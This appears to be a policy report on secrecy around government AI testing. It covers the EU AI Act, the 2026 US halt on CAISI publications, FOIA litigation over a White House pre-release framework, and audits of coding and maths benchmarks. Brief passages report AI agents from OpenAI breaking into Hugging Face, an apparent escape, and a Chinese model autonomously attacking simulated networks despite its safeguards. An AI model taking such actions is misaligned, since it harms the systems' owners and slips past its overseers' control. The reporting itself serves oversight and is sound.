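Article 78 also restricts publication by requiring the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect intellectual property, trade secrets and source code, as well as inspections, legal proceedings, national security and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings.

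How much the public learns will depend on how broadly officials read Article 78. Under a narrow reading, Heron's code and training details would be protected, but the Commission could still announce that it had tested Heron's hacking ability and found a serious problem. Under a broad reading, almost any bad result would be commercially sensitive, because it might drive away customers. A cautious official may prefer the broad reading, because a leaked secret is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unpublished report.

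The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes some information public. Developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models give the AI Office a report on each model and a safety framework describing how they manage serious risks.

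The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a model report must describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the protections. The developer writes the summary, as with an American system card, and the code does not require the Commission to publish its own view alongside it.

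The Act also applies to general-purpose models only if they are placed on the EU market. Only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it launched, so the Commission would probably have struggled to demand access then. The EU's cybersecurity agency received the older Mythos 5 because Anthropic chose to provide it.

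## How the United States stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Wall Street Journal. The White House had issued an executive order on AI testing the week before, but the order contains no instruction for CAISI to stop publishing. CAISI has since published at least two more evaluations, both of Chinese models.

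Much of this history comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The table separates their accounts from what anyone can check.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI's new director loses his post after four days | News reports; unnamed sources for the White House's part in it |
| May | A notice about new testing agreements disappears from CAISI's website | The missing notice; unnamed sources for who ordered its removal |
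| June 2 | President Trump signs the executive order | Published text |
| By June 9 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing | Unnamed sources |
| June 26 | Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let CAISI publish | Published letter |
| July 17 and 23 | CAISI publishes evaluations of two Chinese models | Published reports |
| August 3–4 | The White House finishes its testing framework and tells companies it will stay private | Unnamed officials and other unnamed sources |
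| October | The White House plans to have three CAISI officials report to it | Unnamed officials |
| November | The administration replaces the National Cyber Director | Official announcement; an unnamed source for the reason |

### An earlier report that never came out

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, had left research unpublished before. In autumn 2024, experts met alongside a security conference to attack AI models already in commercial use, an exercise called red teaming. They wrote a report on the weaknesses they found and the attacks they used. One of them later confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report never came out. The participant pointed out that this was in January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, but did not say whether the two were connected.

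When WIRED investigated that August, several people told the magazine that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

If these people are right, officials were guessing at what their successors would dislike, and they may have guessed wrong. In July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of red teaming. But it also called for removing terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from a NIST framework, so officials had some reason to be nervous. A former NIST employee told WIRED that releasing similar studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden.

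### CAISI's director and a missing notice

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the White House's feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

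The Journal's sources described a political quarrel rather than a conflict of interest, although an administration might reasonably worry about a director who would be testing his former employer's models. Whatever the reason, CAISI's staff had seen the White House remove their director within a week.

At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this account to a senior Commerce official who spoke to the news site The Information. If it is accurate, the White House had a direct role in running CAISI about two months before the halt.

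The notice that disappeared was CAISI's May 5 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove it. In it, NIST also said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, so removing the notice took away the official source for that figure, which news outlets had already reported.

### What the executive order says about testing

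The White House abruptly postponed a signing of the order in May after inviting top AI executives to attend, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft was almost identical to the version Trump signed on June 2.

In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes between the draft order and the final one. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30. The White House also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies in charge must consult.

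Those agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order, as published in the Federal Register, makes them jointly responsible for building the classified benchmark of hacking ability. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST) and the president's science adviser. The order does not mention CAISI.

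The text is less clear about who decides which models count as covered frontier models. Under the order, the agencies are to "determine the threshold", but the director of the NSA is to make "such a determination". Read literally, this means that he sets the threshold, but it could also mean that he decides whether each model reaches it. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building is covered, but the order doesn't specify who answers. The NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. NIST is not on this second list, so its influence on the final decision is uncertain.

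The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Budd takes this to mean that the NSA director decides when to share. The text could also be read as leaving the decision to the agencies jointly, because the clause about sharing is part of their joint task and comes before the sentence about the director. In that case, a developer that wants to know why its model is covered could also make its case to the Treasury or CISA.

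Developers take part voluntarily. Developers of a covered model can give the government early access to it and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it next. Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often describe it as a period before public release.

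The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. These aims give a reason to classify the benchmark, but they don't explain a halt to all of CAISI's reports, including those on biology and chemistry. The order doesn't specify what officials should do if they find a serious problem. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a researcher could not sue under it for an assessment.

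### The halt reported on June 9

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt a week after Trump signed the order, in a story that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal's sources said Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing while the administration implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

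The sources described a struggle over who should control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a larger part, and some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. Others were upset with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo the White House published the same week as the order mentions security officials in its section on AI threats but leaves out CAISI.

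OpenAI sided with CAISI. It talked to officials about preserving the centre's power and publicly called for it to have more money and responsibility. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer CAISI, because it was familiar with the centre and CAISI can't block a release. Analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if they feared that security officials would judge a model too risky. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the industry down.

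The White House did not explain the halt in its public response. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together, and she praised Cairncross. The website Gizmodo reported in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* that neither the White House nor CAISI immediately replied to its request for comment.

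There is a reasonable case for a short pause. While officials were deciding what to classify, CAISI might have published a hacking result that they later wanted to keep secret and could not take back. They might also have wanted to stop two parts of the government from publishing conflicting judgements of the same model. These reasons are strongest for hacking tests during the 60 days the order allowed for setting up the new process, and much weaker for tests in other fields or once the process was in place.

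### Senator Budd's letter and two reports on Chinese models

On June 26, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported halt. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued for publishing partly on competitive grounds. He wrote that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had publicly shown how Chinese models compare with American ones. Its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models could help businesses avoid unsafe products. He did not ask who had ordered the halt, and he set no deadline for a reply.

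Three weeks later, on July 17, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had made available for anyone to download. CAISI had finished the work on July 8. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its launch, with general abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. CAISI also tested the model's safeguards, which it had not done in its report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. It also helped develop software attacks, though it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

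On July 23, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. The two institutes reported the following results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score for exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 32% | 24% | Not given in the text |
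| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | Not given in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. CAISI also noted that the simulation had no active defenders and included a deliberate route for the attacker. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from trying. Defenders got this warning four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the model for download. Nobody could have recalled the model after its release.

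The two reports show that the halt was not total, at least by July. Budd had asked for more reports like these, but there is no public evidence that his letter prompted them. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or approved these two reports individually. An exemption would fit the White House framework, which reportedly leaves out models that anyone can download. It would let CAISI report openly on a model like Kimi K3 while American models went through a secret review.

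Security alone doesn't explain that division. CAISI and UK AISI tested the best American models with safeguards disabled and published the hacking results for comparison, so officials did not consider every such result too dangerous to release. A government that publishes the weaknesses of its rivals' models but not those of its own companies' models also gives buyers a one-sided picture, even if every published result is accurate.

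Politics may have made reports on Chinese models more welcome. Straight Arrow News, citing Axios, reports that the administration considered barring Americans from using some Chinese companies' software without a licence, but officials who feared harming innovation prevailed. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 includes Z.ai's revenue and market value, which don't measure the model's safety but would interest someone judging a competitor.

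In the days between the two reports, CAISI lost another director when Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, confirmed that he was resigning after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily. The same month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI.

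### The framework finished in August

The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. On August 3, a White House official said it was ready. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official gave no details. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also would not disclose the testing measures or say when companies would start using the framework.

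Reports differ on how much the companies knew about the framework before the August 4 briefing. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's Croatian-language article *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. On the morning of the briefing, sources said that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

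At the briefing, officials told the companies that the framework would stay private. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, Semafor reported. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the document private. An official had earlier told Axios that being unclassified was not reason enough for the White House to publish the document, but that did not explain the decision to withhold it.

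According to tportal, the White House planned to share its criteria for covered models and its methods for testing hacking ability only with developers and researchers who need them. Companies can learn the rules this way, but a start-up may not know whether it needs the rules without seeing them first.

The length of the review is also uncertain. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, but a columnist for Semafor writes that officials are asking companies to submit models 30 days before release. The framework may have made the maximum the normal period, or the columnist may have simplified the order. People outside the process can't check which is true without the framework's text.

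Several other basic facts are missing:

- how a developer applies for a review, and which companies have agreed to take part;
- what officials do when a model does badly, and whether a developer can challenge their judgement;
- whether CAISI runs any of the tests, and whether it may publish results for a model under review;
- how officials choose the trusted partners that receive a model early.

Both opponents and supporters of regulation have criticized the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence, but because the framework is unpublished, Thierer can't check whether companies can refuse in practice. In early September, more than two dozen organizations from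 the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still had not released it.

### Closer White House control

By October, the administration had changed CAISI's name to include "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the renamed center as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The center had a similar role before, so the new name alone does not explain the lack of reports.

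A change in who supervises the staff could matter more. On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the publication that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the president's AI advisers. CNA could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

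In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages. An informal arrangement would leave CAISI formally within the Commerce Department, and outsiders would find it hard to tell who had approved or blocked a report.

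Some critics fear that the White House could alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this focus overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

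Others think closer ties to the president might bring more money and influence to CAISI, which has a small budget and no permanent director. Better coordination could also help if several agencies want to test the same model in the same few weeks. But CAISI could get these benefits without giving the White House control over its reports. For example, White House officials could set testing priorities while NIST decides what to publish.

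Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, according to the Associated Press, which did not name the members or report any answer. The White House did not answer the AP's questions about CAISI but sent a statement saying that Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

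Later in November, the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer and a former senior cybersecurity executive at companies including Unilever. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that Trump supported firing Cairncross because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. The Journal reported that Cairncross had clashed with other officials and the industry over AI oversight, but did not link his removal to the halt.

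Davies inherits the post's role under the June order, including a say in which models count as covered. If she also takes over Cairncross's role in managing CAISI, she could let it publish evaluations again. She will face a less friendly Congress from January 2027, when Democrats take control. They have already complained that the administration was slow to explain recent outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies caused by patches for software flaws that AI had found.

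## What freedom-of-information requests have obtained

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. People have used it to request the White House's framework for reviewing AI models, but the government has not released the text. One group has obtained 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, and a list describing 30 other records that officials refuse to release. The list gives the framework's title, date and length, and shows that weeks before officials finished the framework, they were telling AI companies which organisations could have early access to models.

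Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that aims to stop the United States from becoming more authoritarian, asked for the rules of the review process. It did not ask for test results, so even a complete victory in court would not release any.

### The requests of August 7

Protect Democracy sent nearly identical letters to four agencies on August 7, 2026, a few days after a White House official said the framework was finished. The agencies were the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. They did not include the NSA, which decides which models are covered, or CAISI's parent agency, NIST. In Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for:

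- the full text of the framework;
- records identifying the companies that officials had included, invited or considered;
- the legal authority for the framework;
- the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE;
- the companies in GOLD EAGLE;
- the legal authority for GOLD EAGLE.

GOLD EAGLE is the software-vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order called for. The White House announced on July 14 that it had already begun taking in and prioritizing vulnerabilities from many industries. It did not name the participating companies or explain the terms. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the programme depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. Those protections were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them, and a senior official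 had said without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

Protect Democracy used that deadline to argue for a fast reply, because Congress would vote on protections for a programme whose terms it had not seen. It also argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so information about the reviews would soon be out of date. In its later lawsuit, it added a third reason, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI and independent investigators had published detailed reports on the break-in within about six weeks, but outsiders could not find out whether the government's framework tests for that kind of escape.

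FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to respond, and ten calendar days to decide whether to speed up an urgent request. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Its own figures give this some support. It reported a backlog of 144 requests for April to June, when it processed 110 and received 13 (ONCD, 2026). At that rate, it would need about four months to clear the backlog. The science office asked Protect Democracy to send its letter another way. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer the request for faster handling within ten days.

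Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also requested a copy of the framework. He told the Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order do not have executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. ONCD later relied on a form of that privilege in its reply to Protect Democracy.

### The lawsuit and the redacted pages

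Protect Democracy sued the four agencies on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that a judge can issue before deciding the whole case. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to hand over whatever the law did not exempt by September 30, along with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Protect Democracy told the court that it was not seeking the classified benchmark or the threshold.

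The science office released the 132 pages within two weeks of the lawsuit. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, published images of some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He found that they revealed almost nothing except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

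On September 15, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories, which Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits, lists in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Protect Democracy still wanted the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes, and the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies. It replaced its requests for lists of the companies taking part with a request for documents identifying the "trusted partners", the organisations that may use a covered model before its general release.

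ONCD replied for all four agencies on October 30 and withheld every record it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that ONCD withheld the records despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. ONCD may not have broken that agreement. Before the two sides settled, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told Marcus that she expected to agree on a production schedule, and an agency can meet a schedule while claiming that every page is exempt.

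### What the October index reveals

ONCD's reply covered 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny, which worked from the letter and the Vaughn index that Protect Democracy posted online, describes them as follows:

| Records | Dates in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
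| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The framework is only seven pages long, so it is unlikely to contain much technical detail about how the government tests models. Its date fits the White House's claim to have met the August 1 deadline. But Forlini described companies reviewing the "current draft" on August 4, so the withheld document may not be the final version. Legally, an agency can withhold a draft more easily than a finished policy.

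The 28 messages give the best evidence that the review process is in use. All are emails except one letter from the Commerce Department. The index describes them as identifying partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, more than a month before the framework and before the deadline for setting the threshold that defines a covered model. Either officials were approving partners before the rules were finished, or they applied the term "covered" to those models later. ONCD said it withheld the messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security purposes, which suggests that AI companies propose some of their customers and officials decide which ones to approve.

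The agencies identified only one document on legal authority, the draft executive order, which includes a discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Trump signed the final order nine days after the date on the draft. If the agencies searched properly, they have no later document explaining the legal basis for the framework or GOLD EAGLE. The government may not need a specific statute to run a voluntary programme, but it would need one to compel a company to take part.

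The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The programme may have no written terms, or another agency may hold them. Protect Democracy did not sue the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, which both helped launch the programme.

### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for reasons of national defence or foreign policy. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, officials must have followed the procedures in Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, and the information must meet the order's criteria. ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

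This claim seems to conflict with an official's statement to reporters in early August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 lets them do so even after someone has requested a record, but only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's head or another designated senior official. The official may also have spoken imprecisely, or only some passages may be classified. A judge will probably want to know who classified the framework and when.

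The exemption is easier to defend for the 28 messages. A foreign spy agency trying to steal an unreleased model could use a list of trusted partners to decide whose computers to break into. But the government would still have to explain how it emailed classified information to private companies, since recipients normally need security clearances.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or allows secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the same law that protects companies in GOLD EAGLE from lawsuits. The Act exempts from FOIA "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government. A threat indicator might be the address of a server that hackers use. A list of customers is not obviously either, and the framework seems an even worse fit because officials wrote it themselves and shared it with companies. The Act's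 expiry date probably makes little difference, since its protections continue for information the government received before the Act expires.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside the government. ONCD claims it only for the trusted-partner messages. The government must show that the companies normally keep the information private, which is plausible for a list of customers, since a competitor could use it to poach them. It is less clear that the exemption covers everything in the messages, because the government itself decided which customers to approve and would have written any conditions attached to its approval.

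Exemption 5 protects communications that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD claims three privileges under it. The deliberative-process privilege covers advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision, the attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice, and the presidential-communications privilege covers communications with the president and his close advisers about his decisions. All three fit the draft executive order well, because lawyers discussed it while the president was deciding what to sign, and officials might give less candid advice if they expected to read it in the press.

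The deliberative-process privilege fits the framework less well. If the framework is final, it records a decision rather than the debate before it, and courts have generally not allowed agencies to use this privilege to hide the rules they apply. Showing the framework to companies also weakens any claim that it is internal. The presidential privilege could be harder to overcome because it can protect a final document and cover a whole record. In an earlier case, *Council on American-Islamic Relations*, the Department of Homeland Security used the presidential privilege to withhold an entire report on screening people who enter the country.

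In November, the administration also used presidential privilege to withhold a legal memo on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. A White House official called this "standard procedure" for memos in which cabinet secretaries advise the president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). That explanation would be hard to apply to a framework written for AI companies to follow.

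### How a requester can contest the refusal

In a Colorado case published by the U.S. Courts, the judge explained that the agency bears the burden of justifying each refusal, that courts read the exemptions narrowly, and that judges don't defer to the agency's decision. In practice, though, judges give considerable weight to officials' sworn statements about national security, so Exemption 1 is difficult to defeat if the paperwork is in order.

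Protect Democracy can challenge the search, for example by asking why it produced no GOLD EAGLE terms. It can also request a more detailed index or ask the judge to read the records in private. For most exemptions, the government must also show that it reasonably expects disclosure to cause harm, which may be difficult for passages officials have already described to the press.

Even when part of a record is exempt, an agency must release any other part that it can reasonably separate. ONCD claims that it cannot separate anything in any of the 60 pages. This is a strong claim about a seven-page framework that presumably includes some ordinary administrative text, such as how to apply for a review. In the trusted-partner messages, the government could perhaps black out the partners' names and release the conditions of access.

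Judges can decide almost line by line how much of a document the government must release. The Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026) describes the newspaper's request for a two-page document listing any security clearances held by Elon Musk. The judge later let the government remove more information from the second page on national-security grounds.

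Protect Democracy might not be able to use this argument for records withheld under Exemption 3. According to FOIA Advisor, one court has held that, since Congress amended FOIA in 2016, agencies need not separate out the harmless parts of records properly withheld under that exemption. ONCD claims Exemption 3 for 29 of the 30 records, all but the draft executive order. If the judge takes the same view and accepts that the cybersecurity law covers those records, the government could withhold even their harmless passages. However, the government's use of the cybersecurity law looks like the weakest of its main claims.

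As of December 4, news coverage had not reported a ruling on any of the exemptions.

### Whether the framework is a set of rules

In its complaint, Protect Democracy argues that the government runs a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in which officials decide which AI models companies may release, when and to whom. The group's main evidence is the June export-control directive against Anthropic, which gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Officials then let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls on June 30. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to restrict its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted.

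A business that cannot use a model its competitor already has may lose customers, and it has no way to learn why officials left it out. In its request, Protect Democracy also argues that political donors might get better treatment. It cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Trump has taken a close interest in companies' political donations, but gives no example of favouritism in the review process.

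These events show that officials can restrict access to a model, but not that the framework gives them that power. They happened before the framework was finished, and the action against Anthropic rested on export-control law. The June order describes the framework as voluntary, and no public evidence shows that officials have used it to block a release. The seven pages may only explain how a developer can volunteer a model and what happens next. If so, Protect Democracy has overstated its case, but the government could prove that most simply by releasing the text.

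The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Officials have also noted that the framework is still changing. Protect Democracy has not requested the tests, so the security argument is strongest for the partners' names. The names are also the hardest case because the public would need them to check for favouritism.

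### Information requests in Britain

UK AISI is part of a government department, so people can request its records under Britain's own Freedom of Information Act, passed in 2000. Several of that Act's exemptions could apply to its tests:

| Section | What it protects | Where it could apply | Must officials weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | Cyber tests run with GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency | No |
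| 24 | National security more generally | Dangerous findings in biology or hacking | Yes |
| 27 | Relations with other countries, and information they gave in confidence | Joint tests with CAISI | Yes |
| 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | A developer's documents about an unreleased model | Not under the Act, though the law of confidence allows some disclosures in the public interest |
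| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Scores that could harm a developer's sales | Yes |

Officials would probably cite sections 24, 41 and 43 to refuse a request for the o1 biology findings that UK AISI withheld in 2024. Under sections 24 and 43, they would have to show that the case for secrecy outweighed the public interest in disclosure. The four American exemptions that ONCD has claimed contain no public-interest test.

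British requesters can challenge a refusal without first going to court. They can ask the department to review it and then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order disclosure. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. Section 23 is the hardest exemption to overcome, because it can cover even harmless information if it came from an intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, so the exemption could cover anything the centre gives UK AISI for a test.

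## What withholding costs verification, oversight and trust

Critics say that secrecy about government tests lets errors go uncorrected, shields bad methods from challenge, keeps legislators from judging the testers, favours well-connected companies and erodes public trust. The evidence for some of these effects is much better than for others. Publishing also has drawbacks, some of which secrecy avoids.

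### Who finds the errors in a test

People who write a test miss mistakes that others might notice, so opening the test to more people should expose its faults sooner. Three audits partly support this argument. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* cover public tests of programming skill. The third audit covers a private mathematics test, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the corrections.

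| Test | Who could read the questions | Who checked them | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | OpenAI, which had put the set together | At least 59.4% of 138 audited problems |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | Anyone | OpenAI, which had recommended the test | About 30% of 731 problems |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI and, for most questions, OpenAI | Epoch AI | 42% of 350 problems corrected or removed |

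SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix, and hidden checks test whether it works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them. Most often, the checks required a detail that the model had no way of knowing. In one problem, the checks required a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the problem, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

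OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole set. The rate is probably lower among the problems it did not audit. The 82 problems with confirmed faults make up 16% of all 500.

Public access wasn't enough to remove these faults, which were still there 18 months after the test problems became public in August 2024. OpenAI began to suspect the test when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Confirming the suspicion took a great deal of skilled labour.

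Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath without making the questions public. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's account.

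That result is the best reply to worries about hidden errors, since even a badly flawed test may rank models correctly. But a government that sets a threshold needs the score itself to be accurate. If errors lower every score by ten points, a model that should trigger a review may score below the threshold.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro is the best evidence for openness. OpenAI did not write that test, but it could check 731 of the problems because they were public. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Separately, teams of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test, which it had made only after finding faults in SWE-bench Verified. If the authors had kept every problem private, nobody else could have done this audit without their permission.

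Careful review found the faults in all three cases, and public access mainly affected who could do the review. When a government keeps a test secret, finding mistakes depends on its staff having the time and the will to check their own work. CAISI has a small budget and may not be able to assign six engineers to every problem.

Even when a government finds a fault, secrecy can stop the people affected from hearing about it. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) says that the red-teaming report NIST never published described weaknesses in a government standard for testing AI. The warning could have helped companies using that standard.

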